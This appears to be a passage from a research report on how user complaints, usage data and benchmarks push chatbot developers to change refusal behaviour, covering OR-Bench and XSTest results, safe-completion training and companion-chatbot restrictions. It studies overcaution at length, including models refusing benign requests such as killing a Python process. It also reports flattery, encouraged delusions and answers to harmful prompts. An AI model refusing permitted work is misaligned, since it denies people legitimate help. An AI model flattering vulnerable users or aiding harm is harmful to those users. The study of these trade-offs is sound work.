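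He applied the method to logs from 15 models, some of which appeared in more than one set of conversations. That gave 13 combinations of model and conversation set with enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and it shrank to 9.8 points by the January 2024 version.

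Simple comparisons can greatly exaggerate how many users a chatbot loses by refusing requests. Users of the model Koala-13b were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but when Kireyev compared similar prompts, the gap shrank to about 3 points, which could be chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whether or not they get an answer. A developer who looked only at the raw figures would blame the restriction for losing users who would have left anyway.

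Usage can also mislead in the opposite direction, because attempts to get past a restriction count as engagement and look like loyalty. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make users more likely to continue. Kireyev found that 78% of the non-blank messages they sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the request that the model had just declined. His data come from research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers, and they cover only the next message in a conversation, so they can't show how many ordinary subscribers cancel because of refusals.

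Users who want fewer refusals can also switch to a competitor. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used LMArena votes to model how people choose between chatbots. They found that proprietary models refused more often than open-source models, which generally gave worse answers. The stricter policies let open-source models compete for risky prompts. A company that loses users this way has a commercial reason to loosen its restrictions, even if none of those users complained.

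### Appeals, error reports and large customers

Unlike the other signals, an appeal or error report contains the blocked request and the user's reason for making it, so a reviewer can distinguish a mistaken refusal from a correct one. Anthropic, for example, has appeal forms and has promised to return a reason whenever a flagged Fable 5 request sent through the API is refused, which should make such reports easier to write. But reviewing reports takes time, and a user's stated reason can be false. The reports also come from people who know that a restriction stopped them and care enough to fill in a form, so professionals are probably overrepresented compared with casual users.

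There is less public evidence about requests from large customers because companies negotiate in private. Businesses that build companion apps or customer-service bots on another company's model lose users after refusals but cannot control how often the model refuses, as Kireyev points out. They therefore have an incentive to ask the developer for a change. They can also move to another model, but that would alter the quality, speed and price of their service.

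Business customers may already face looser limits than the public. According to *Dual Standards* (2026), Gemini and ChatGPT moderated sensitive statements more strictly on their websites than through their APIs. This doesn't prove that customers asked for looser limits, because developers may expect businesses to add their own filters.

A customer does not always get its way either. The companion app Replika used OpenAI's technology in 2020, and its users often had sexual conversations with their chatbots. Some OpenAI employees thought this was too risky, while others argued that adults should decide for themselves. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not yet have ChatGPT to protect or a mass audience to please, so the case may be a poor guide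 to how it would treat a large customer today.

### People whom these channels miss

The victim of a scammer who used a chatbot has no conversation to rate and no subscription to cancel, and may not know that a chatbot was involved. Victims who do find out have to go to a court, a regulator or a journalist, so their complaints reach the company as outside pressure, usually more slowly than users' complaints do.

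Complaints from users' relatives can take longer to get a response than complaints from users. OpenAI responded over a single weekend to users annoyed by ChatGPT's flattery. Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

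Users can also be satisfied with a chatbot that is harming them. In March 2025, a month before the HH update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, and in its product metrics these people would have looked like some of its keenest users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish how often ChatGPT caused the crisis, but they show why a high rating is weak evidence that an answer was harmless.

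Other users never learn that a developer withheld something from them. While Fable 5's limits were hidden, a researcher who received deliberately weakened help could easily have concluded that the model was bad at the task. If that researcher had given the answer a thumbs-down, Anthropic would have learned that the answer was poor, but not that its restriction was the cause.

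## Cutting refusal rates from one model generation to the next

Much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from its training and usually changes only when the developer releases a new version, however users express their dissatisfaction. From 2023 onwards, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all released models that refused fewer harmless requests than their predecessors. Some of these models also answered slightly more dangerous requests, while others answered many more.

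### How a model learns to refuse too much

In ordinary refusal training, developers sort requests into ones the model should answer and ones it should decline, and reward the model for following that division. If a user asks how to make a bomb, for example, the right response is a short apology.

OpenAI used a more elaborate method to train o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI gave a model its written safety policy along with each request, recorded the model's reasoning and answer, and threw out the unsafe answers. It then trained on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that the model learned to recall the policy for itself.

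A chatbot trained to refuse harmful requests has to generalise from its training examples to requests it has never seen. Words such as "kill" and "bomb" are common in the requests it learned to refuse, so a harmless request that contains one can lead it to refuse. Killing a Python process, for example, just means stopping a running program, but *OR-Bench* cites a 2023 thread on the forum Hacker News titled "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process".

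Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, call this sensitivity to particular words lexical overfitting. When they asked Meta's Llama 2 where to buy a can of coke, it replied that the question contained a harmful and illegal request. Misread words don't explain every refusal, though. Asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, Llama 2 identified the question as being about a game but still refused to answer.

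*OR-Bench* cites research in which adding safety examples to a model's training made it safer but also made it refuse safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. The effect is strongest near the model's safety decision boundary, the line between what it answers and what it refuses. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that models refused harmless prompts near this boundary far more often than harmless prompts from a general pool. Llama 2 models refused relatively few prompts from the general pool but many more near the boundary, while DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate differed less between the two sets.

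Reliance on wording also lets dangerous requests through. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for details of an electrical circuit that ignites a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 supplied the figures when they phrased the request as an engineering calculation, but refused when they began with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance" and asked for the same information.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

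XSTest pairs safe prompts with similar unsafe ones. The safe prompts fall into ten types, including figures of speech, historical events and questions about fictional characters. Each of the 200 unsafe prompts changes a safe one as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones.

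Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand. They counted a response that only suggested an alternative as a full refusal, and one that both refused and answered as a partial refusal. Llama 2, for example, declined to promote killing and then listed ways to pass time at an airport. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts and answered only one unsafe prompt. A small model from the French company Mistral fully refused 0.8% of the safe prompts but complied with more unsafe prompts than any other model tested.

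XSTest soon became too easy for newer models, and *OR-Bench* is both harder and much larger. It used Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, to write harmful requests in ten categories and then rewrite each one into five harmless requests that a cautious model might still decline. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless, and about 80,000 passed. Llama 3 refused a borderline one that asks for "legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered". A harder subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused. The benchmark also includes about 600 harmful prompts to catch models that answer too much.

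Developers run similar tests for their system cards. Anthropic tests its models on requests that break its rules and on benign requests, and has added harder versions of both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses difficult conversations based on real ChatGPT use. OpenAI chose them because earlier models handled them badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also runs these tests without the separate filters used in the finished product, so the results describe the model's own behaviour.

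A refusal rate is hard to interpret unless you know which test produced it. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the prompts in the full OR-Bench set and 99.8% of those in the hard subset. Ordinary users would have seen a far lower rate than either, because few people send prompts written to provoke refusals.

### The link between refusing harmful and harmless prompts

*OR-Bench* tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The paper concludes that most models simply accept more over-refusal in exchange for safety.

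The test's design may exaggerate the link. Its creators estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that passed the vote are actually harmful, which in a set of 80,000 would be some 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. The hard subset consists of prompts that models refused, and models are especially likely to refuse mislabelled prompts, so it may contain many of them. A model that correctly refused those prompts would look oversensitive.

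Even if the correlation is accurate, it reflects the choices developers had made by 2024 and doesn't prove that every cut in refusals must make a model less safe. The January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 refused almost the same share of the hard harmless prompts, 12.7% and 12.1%. But GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 37.9% of the harmful prompts, and GPT-4 answered only 7.0%.

Models also differ in how many more harmless requests they refuse when they become more cautious. OR-Bench tested four models with an added system prompt that told them to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused around 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more harmless ones. Mistral Large had a much better tradeoff, with increases of about 20% and 10%.

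### The early cuts: Claude, Llama and GPT-3.5

The table gives OR-Bench results for successive models from four developers. All the models took the same tests through their APIs with no system prompt.

| Model | Hard harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% |
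| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% | 5.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 38.4% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% | 37.9% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 preview | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, first version | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 0.6% |

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, after the complaints about Claude 2.1, it claimed to have reduced over-refusal. The improvement on the hard subset was small, and *OR-Bench* notes that Claude 3 Opus was too conservative even to serve as one of the judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more, refusing fewer than half as many harmless prompts as Opus. It answered 3.0% of the harmful prompts, compared with 1.9% for Opus, but that difference is only about seven prompts and could be chance. Anthropic seems to have taught the model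 to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, since a general shift towards answering should have let through more of the harmful ones.

The timing makes it plausible that complaints about Claude 2.1 encouraged Anthropic to reduce refusals, but timing is weak evidence. Anthropic could also see the problem in its own tests and had competitors whose models refused less.

Meta first loosened Llama 2 by removing its recommended system prompt, without retraining the model. Röttger and colleagues report that the developers did this in response to an early version of their paper and other criticism. With the system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts in XSTest and partially refused another 21.6%. Without it, full refusals fell to 14% and partial ones to 15.6%. The model would now explain how to build a weapon in Minecraft, but it still refused to help a user beat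 their partner at checkers, on the grounds that this was not appropriate or ethical.

Removing the system prompt seems to have weakened protection only slightly. OR-Bench tested Llama 2 without one, and the 70B version answered only 0.3% of the harmful prompts, so the system prompt could have prevented at most that share of answers on this test.

Llama 3 was a much larger change and brought a much larger increase in harmful prompts answered. The 70B model refused 37.7% of the hard harmless prompts, compared with 96.0% for Llama 2, but the share of harmful prompts it answered rose from 0.3% to 21.3%. Llama 3.1 continued in the same direction. Meta's guidelines, quoted in *OR-Bench*, prohibited the model from rejecting a prompt if "a plausible, safe response is possible". That rule alone wouldn't require answering harmful prompts.

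Some of the increase came from sexual content, where developers disagree about what counts as harmful. Llama 3.1 70B answered 68.5% of the harmful sexual prompts and only 2.2% of those about self-harm. But it also answered 41.0% of the prompts about deception and 26.0% of those about illegal acts, so more permissive treatment of sexual content can't explain the whole increase.

Two successive updates to GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced refusals but had different effects on safety. In June 2023 refusals of hard harmless prompts fell by 19 percentage points, while answers to harmful prompts rose by less than 3. In January 2024 refusals fell by another 26 points, but answers to harmful prompts rose by 30. OR-Bench describes the early over-refusal as a fault that OpenAI fixed at the expense of safety. That is an inference from the scores, which can't show whether OpenAI was responding to complaints or knew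 the fix would make the model less safe.

By contrast, Google's refusal rate on the hard harmless prompts rose from 9.7% with Gemini 1.0 Pro to 88.0% with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also answered almost none of the harmful prompts. So later models did not all become looser, even while users were complaining about refusals.

Academics as well as dissatisfied users pressed for looser models. Röttger and colleagues, for example, tested Llama 2 and criticised it in their paper. They also sent Mistral examples of its model complying with unsafe prompts. They report that Mistral soon added a note that the model was deliberately unmoderated, and created an optional "guardrail" system prompt. That prompt made the model's behaviour less unsafe but raised its rate of full refusals on safe prompts from 0.8% to 9.6%.

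### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's guidelines had long accepted that some useful answers could also help wrongdoers. In the 2024 version that *OR-Bench* quotes, OpenAI told its models to assume good intentions and to answer a shopkeeper's question about common shoplifting methods. If somebody used the answer to steal, OpenAI would treat this as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and might act against the user's account.

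OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues at the company argue that earlier training was misdirected because it taught models to judge the user's intent from the prompt, which is hard when a request has both honest and harmful uses. The new method focuses on whether the answer is safe. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer to a harmless request; general guidance without operational detail when a subject is restricted; and a polite refusal, with a reason and alternatives, when even general guidance would be unsafe.

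Reinforcement learning then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for both safety and helpfulness, and multiplies the two scores. Suppose a user asks a question about chemicals that either a student or a poisoner might ask. The scores below are invented.

| Possible response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
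| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Under the old approach, a bare refusal could earn full marks if the request counted as unsafe. Under the new one, it earns little more than the dangerous answer, so training pushes the model toward an overview or a helpful refusal. A seriously unsafe answer earns almost nothing however useful it is, but a mild violation can earn more than a fully safe answer if it is helpful enough, as the second row shows. How often this happens depends on how severely OpenAI scores small violations.

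OpenAI changed its rules on illegal activity along with the training. Previously, the model was supposed to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing and any requests that closely resembled them. Under the new policy, it may answer unless the response would make a harmful act materially easier, for example through step-by-step instructions or help with troubleshooting. If a user asks about car thieves' most effective tactics, the model can now give a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should still refuse to provide information that would otherwise be allowed.

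OpenAI says it adopted the new rules because its models had improved. According to Yuan and colleagues, outright refusal suited early models such as 2023's GPT-4, while newer reasoning models can handle finer distinctions. User complaints may also have influenced the decision, since ratings and usage already mattered a great deal to the company, but this is an outsider's inference.

Safe completions loosened some restrictions and tightened others. ChatGPT could now discuss car theft in general terms, but it became stricter with requests that only looked innocent. GPT-5 declined to give the figures that o3 had supplied for the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, and instead referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data. That response would be a full refusal under XSTest's rules because it offers only alternatives, whereas OpenAI's helpfulness score gives it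 some credit.

To test the method, OpenAI took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and generated four answers to each from every model. One comparison used two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The version trained with safe completions gave safer answers to requests with both honest and harmful uses, and was about as safe as the other version on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. The paper reports that this version was also substantially more helpful and that its remaining mistakes were less severe. A comparison of o3 with GPT-5 gave similar results, although those models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

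The controlled comparison is good evidence that a developer can reduce refusals without losing safety, because it isolates the training method. However, the graders judged safety by OpenAI's own policy. Under the new policy, a general answer about car theft is safe, while the old one called for a refusal, so some of the gain in helpfulness may come from the change in policy.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of similar work that replaces bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the same requests off limits and changes only how the model responds to them. People react worst to blunt refusals, so a developer could use a method like this to reduce complaints without having the model answer additional dangerous requests.

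### The models of 2026

By 2026 Anthropic's models refused so few benign requests in its standard tests that the rates had little room to fall. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 0.71% of them, and Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, refused 0.06%. Between the two models, the share of harmful requests that got an unacceptable response rose from 0.73% to 2.16%. Nearly all of the increase came from questions about illegal and controlled substances, on which Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 failed less than 5% of the time.

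Benign requests far outnumber harmful ones in real use, so the new model would probably spare many more people a needless refusal than it would help to do harm. If the two were equally common, the change would be a poor trade, since the model gained 0.65 percentage points on benign requests and lost 1.43 on harmful ones. How much the loss matters depends on what the extra answers to harmful requests contain, which the failure rate doesn't measure.

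According to later Anthropic system cards, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had very low rates of over-refusal but handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models. Anthropic says it largely fixed this on its website, claude.ai, by changing the system prompt. A company that builds a chatbot on Fable 5 through the API would have to write its own instructions.

In the card for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests on sensitive topics. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5, and the system prompt on claude.ai again improved its answers.

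By contrast, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5, a less capable model, refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones on tests of cybersecurity requests in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. The link that OR-Bench found in 2024 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones is therefore still visible within one company's models two years later, although refusal rates on ordinary benign prompts are now tiny.

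OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, handled more harmful requests safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 while refusing fewer harmless ones, a result it calls a Pareto improvement. It also reports that Astra added fewer unnecessary or judgemental warnings. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using conversations it selected and policies it wrote. But the results fit the controlled experiment on safe completions, and the two together suggest that the trade-off has weakened at OpenAI.

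Astra also resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, it refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. The gap may overstate the improvement. In the Astra system card, OpenAI says it wrote the prompts in a similar set of tests specifically to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to score worse.

Both companies released newer models in November 2026, Fable 5.2 on 9 November and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). It also repeats Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. That figure measures how often the filters around the model intervene. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* explains that it comes from Anthropic's early tests in its own products and is not the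 chance that a given request will be refused. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model and that Fable has stronger safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A change in those filters is therefore not evidence of what the model itself has learned to refuse.

A single refusal rate also describes the newest models less well than it described Claude 2.1, because what they refuse increasingly depends on who is asking. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from people whose accounts it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra also applies stricter rules on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. An adult whose account hasn't been flagged may find Astra more willing than GPT-5.6 to answer a question about a software flaw,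 while a flagged user who asks the same question gets a refusal.

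## Restrictions on emotional and sexual conversation

A limit on emotional or sexual conversation changes how a chatbot behaves toward someone who may have confided in it for months, often without refusing anything. A user who is refused an answer about chemistry loses only that answer and can look for it elsewhere. OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to encourage human company when users say they prefer talking to AI. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a sample reply that is friendly but makes clear that ChatGPT is meant to add to the user's relationships with people, not replace them. A user who thinks of ChatGPT as a partner may well take that as a rejection.

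When a chatbot restricts emotional or sexual conversation, users often react as they would to a loss. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts from before and after the companion app Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play. The later posts expressed more sadness, used more terms related to mental health problems and mentioned refunds more often. The paper attributes this to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same individual.

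*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a survey asking Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. They expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, and only a pet would be mourned more. But they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed by losing the companion, which suggests that the mourning differs from a customer's ordinary annoyance.

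Replika's users had chosen an app that sells companionship, so they may be unusually attached to it. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) summarises a later study by De Freitas and colleagues that also covered the launch of GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The study combined 54,861 online posts with seven surveys of 1,452 people in total. Talk of loss and calls to restore the old version increased after both Replika's change and the GPT-5 launch, though the reaction to Replika's was stronger.

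These users want the old character back. A better classifier would satisfy a shopkeeper whose question about shoplifting was blocked by mistake, but it would not restore the character. In four episodes, developers faced complaints about a changed character.

| Change | Date | What users got afterwards | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika ends erotic role-play | Early February 2023 | The old version, for existing users | About 7 weeks |
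| OpenAI replaces GPT-4o with GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o, for paying users, until February 2026 | Days |
| ChatGPT sends sensitive messages to stricter models | September 2025 | A label on rerouted replies, then an end to automatic switching for free users and those on the $5 plan | Weeks for the label, about 11 weeks for the rest |
| ChatGPT becomes stricter over mental health | By October 2025 | A warmer tone, but no erotica | About 4 weeks after Altman promised it |

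### Replika's erotic role-play

Replika's maker, Luka, lets users design a companion and choose whether it is a friend, partner, spouse or mentor. On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority urgently ordered the company to limit its use of Italian users' personal data, according to *Italian DPA Clamps Down on ‘Replika’, An AI Conversational Agent*. Luka faced a fine of up to €20 million for not complying. In the following days, users found that their companions no longer responded to sexual advances and sometimes bluntly asked to change the subject.

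The order probably doesn't fully explain the change, since it covered only the data of users in Italy, while Luka stopped allowing adult content altogether. Business Insider (2023) noted that Luka made the change shortly after Vice reported complaints that some chatbots had become "unbearably sexually aggressive". If those complaints were accurate, Luka had a safety reason for the restriction as well as a legal one.

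Luka did not warn its users about its new filter on erotic messages. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man named Butterworth, who had spent three years with a chatbot called Lily Rose and had "married" it in the app. One day in early February, the chatbot began to rebuff him. The Decoder reported that the filter sometimes also activated during non-erotic conversations about relationships.

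On Friday 24 March, Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that anyone who had joined before 1 February could go back to the earlier version of the app. Vice reported that she told users Replika had been, for some of them, the most supportive relationship they had ever experienced. The announcement came three days after the story about Butterworth, so press coverage may have added to the pressure from users.

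Reports differ on what Luka restored. Vice reported that erotic role-play was back for these users, and Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* (2023) reported the same. Business Insider did too at first, but issued a correction because Kuyda said that Luka was restoring only "version history" and would not support erotic content in future. Both accounts could be true if the old version still behaved as it had before and Luka had only stopped developing erotic role-play.

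Luka therefore loosened the restriction for existing users but kept it for new ones. This was a sensible way to calm the people who had lost something, but it did little to protect children. According to *AI*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, Luka had no age checks until 2 February 2023. The users who could return to the old version had all joined before that date, so some of them may have been minors unless Luka checked their ages afterwards. The Italian authority later fined Luka €5 million and found that its newer age checks were still deficient.

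### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) called the removal a big surprise and found that losing GPT-4o was the biggest single complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff.

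Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user who had named the chatbot wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also found that anger about losing the model was partly anger about losing a choice. Claims about users' rights appeared in 52% of posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed", compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts used such language, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the pattern did not extend to expressions of grief. A developer can satisfy a demand for choice by offering the old model as an option again, and OpenAI did so within days. Futurism's *What Obsession?* reported that only paying subscribers got it back.

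The return of GPT-4o shows how quickly a vocal minority can change what a chatbot offers, although it did not undo a safeguard added after misbehaviour. OpenAI had withdrawn the model because it had a newer one, and had not presented the withdrawal as a safety restriction. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and a petition to keep the model gathered almost 6,000 signatures. The signatories were a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users, but many more may have agreed with them.

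GPT-4o was also the model that OpenAI had updated in April 2025 and then partly rolled back because it flattered users. OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, so users were asking for a model that the company itself considered worse in this respect. It is unclear how large the difference was in August. Clinicians later found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, but they tested a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had improved since August. The August version met OpenAI's standards only 27% of the time on an automated test of mental health conversations and 50% of the time on one for emotional reliance, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's scores on those tests.

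Some campaigners described the newer models as "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment, suggests interpreting the protest as grief rather than a reasoned judgement of the models' abilities. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model attuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, loud demands to keep a model could be a symptom of the dependence that worries its developer.

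Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, offers some evidence that grief does not fully explain the #keep4o campaign. Of 61,846 #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026, 22,879 gave a clear reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% style and quality of response, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal alternative. A post could count under two reasons. The 6,270 accounts posted almost ten times each on average, so the sample represents committed campaigners better than ordinary users. Wu also used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts.

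On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Around that date, posting under the hashtag reached its highest level in Wu's study period, above the August peak, but OpenAI retired the model anyway. Wu's account, written in August 2026, does not mention OpenAI bringing it back a second time. People who could use the API still had access to a fixed version of the model from November 2024.

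The second protest may have failed because OpenAI had by then given users more of what they missed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* show that it introduced the more conversational GPT-5.1, with a wider choice of tones, on 12 November 2025 and added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm in December. OpenAI also gave two weeks' notice this time. Concern about safety had grown too. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" had written that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon, though this was a personal remark, not the company's explanation.

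### Sending sensitive messages to another model

On 2 September 2025, a week after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company set out its plans for users in distress in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*. It promised to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI argued that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

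When users noticed the switching later that month, it seemed to cover much more than the original plan. In a statement on 27 September, Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder interpreted as an expansion of that plan. Users also identified a stricter model named "gpt-5-chat-safety". People who had just regained access to GPT-4o found that some of their messages went to a different model, so for them the restriction partly reversed OpenAI's August concession.

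Subscribers complained that they were paying for a choice that OpenAI could override in secret. One called the menu of models "basically UI theater", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, which noted that users could not turn the switching off. The Decoder later reported complaints from neurodivergent users and people under stress, who had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and now got overcautious reactions to neutral statements.

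Many of these mistakes were predictable because the conversations OpenAI most wanted to catch are very rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 99% of those messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 that show these signs and wrongly flag 9,999 others, or about 100 false alarms for each correct one. Both rates are hypothetical, and OpenAI's router also looks for other kinds of distress, but the company acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations.

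OpenAI first responded by making the switch visible. In October, a post on its user forum, *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)* (2025), quoted the company's description of a new note, "Used GPT-5", that appeared under rerouted replies. The post also defended the switching, arguing that GPT-4o had encouraged dangerous delusions. OpenAI thereby addressed the complaint about secrecy but kept the restriction, much as Anthropic did when it disclosed its limits on Fable 5.

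On 11 December OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, saying in its release notes that it wanted to "maximize choice". But the people who had protested most loudly about the router were paying subscribers, and the change did not cover the more expensive plans. It therefore looks more like a response to the fall in daily users than to their complaints.

OpenAI also made the default model more cautious. In the October 2025 post with the clinicians' results, it reported that a recent update to GPT-5 had cut undesired responses by an estimated 65% in conversations about mental health and by about 80% in those that showed emotional reliance. Free users who lost the router in December therefore had a more cautious default model than in the summer. OpenAI later added "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that help ChatGPT recognise danger in a message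 that would look harmless on its own.

### The adult mode

In February 2025, before the lawsuits, OpenAI relaxed its rules on sexual and violent content in what it called a move away from "AI paternalism". The new rules allowed written erotica in appropriate contexts. OpenAI later added the mental health restrictions, which included reminders to take a break and less direct advice on complicated personal problems.

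On 14 October 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. He said the company would safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". He promised that within weeks ChatGPT would have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o, and that in December it would offer erotica to verified adults. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI* reproduces the post.

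Altman did not say how far the problems had been mitigated, and OpenAI did not publish its test results until 13 days later. In its automated test, the updated GPT-5 met the company's standards in 92% of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27%. The clinicians who judged its answers agreed with one another about what a good answer was only 71% to 77% of the time.

User pressure probably influenced the announcement. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought OpenAI was signalling to dissatisfied users that it had heard them. She also thought OpenAI could win customers from companion apps such as Replika. Musk's xAI had already added a sexualised character to Grok, so competition gave OpenAI another reason to loosen its rules.

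OpenAI released the promised personality with GPT-5.1 on 12 November, but did not release the adult mode in December. It first postponed the mode when Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff to work on the model's intelligence and personality. *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again* (Ekpotu, 2026) reported that the company postponed it again in March 2026, saying that it wanted to concentrate on improvements for more users. Later that month OpenAI shelved the mode indefinitely, telling the Financial Times that it would first carry out long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

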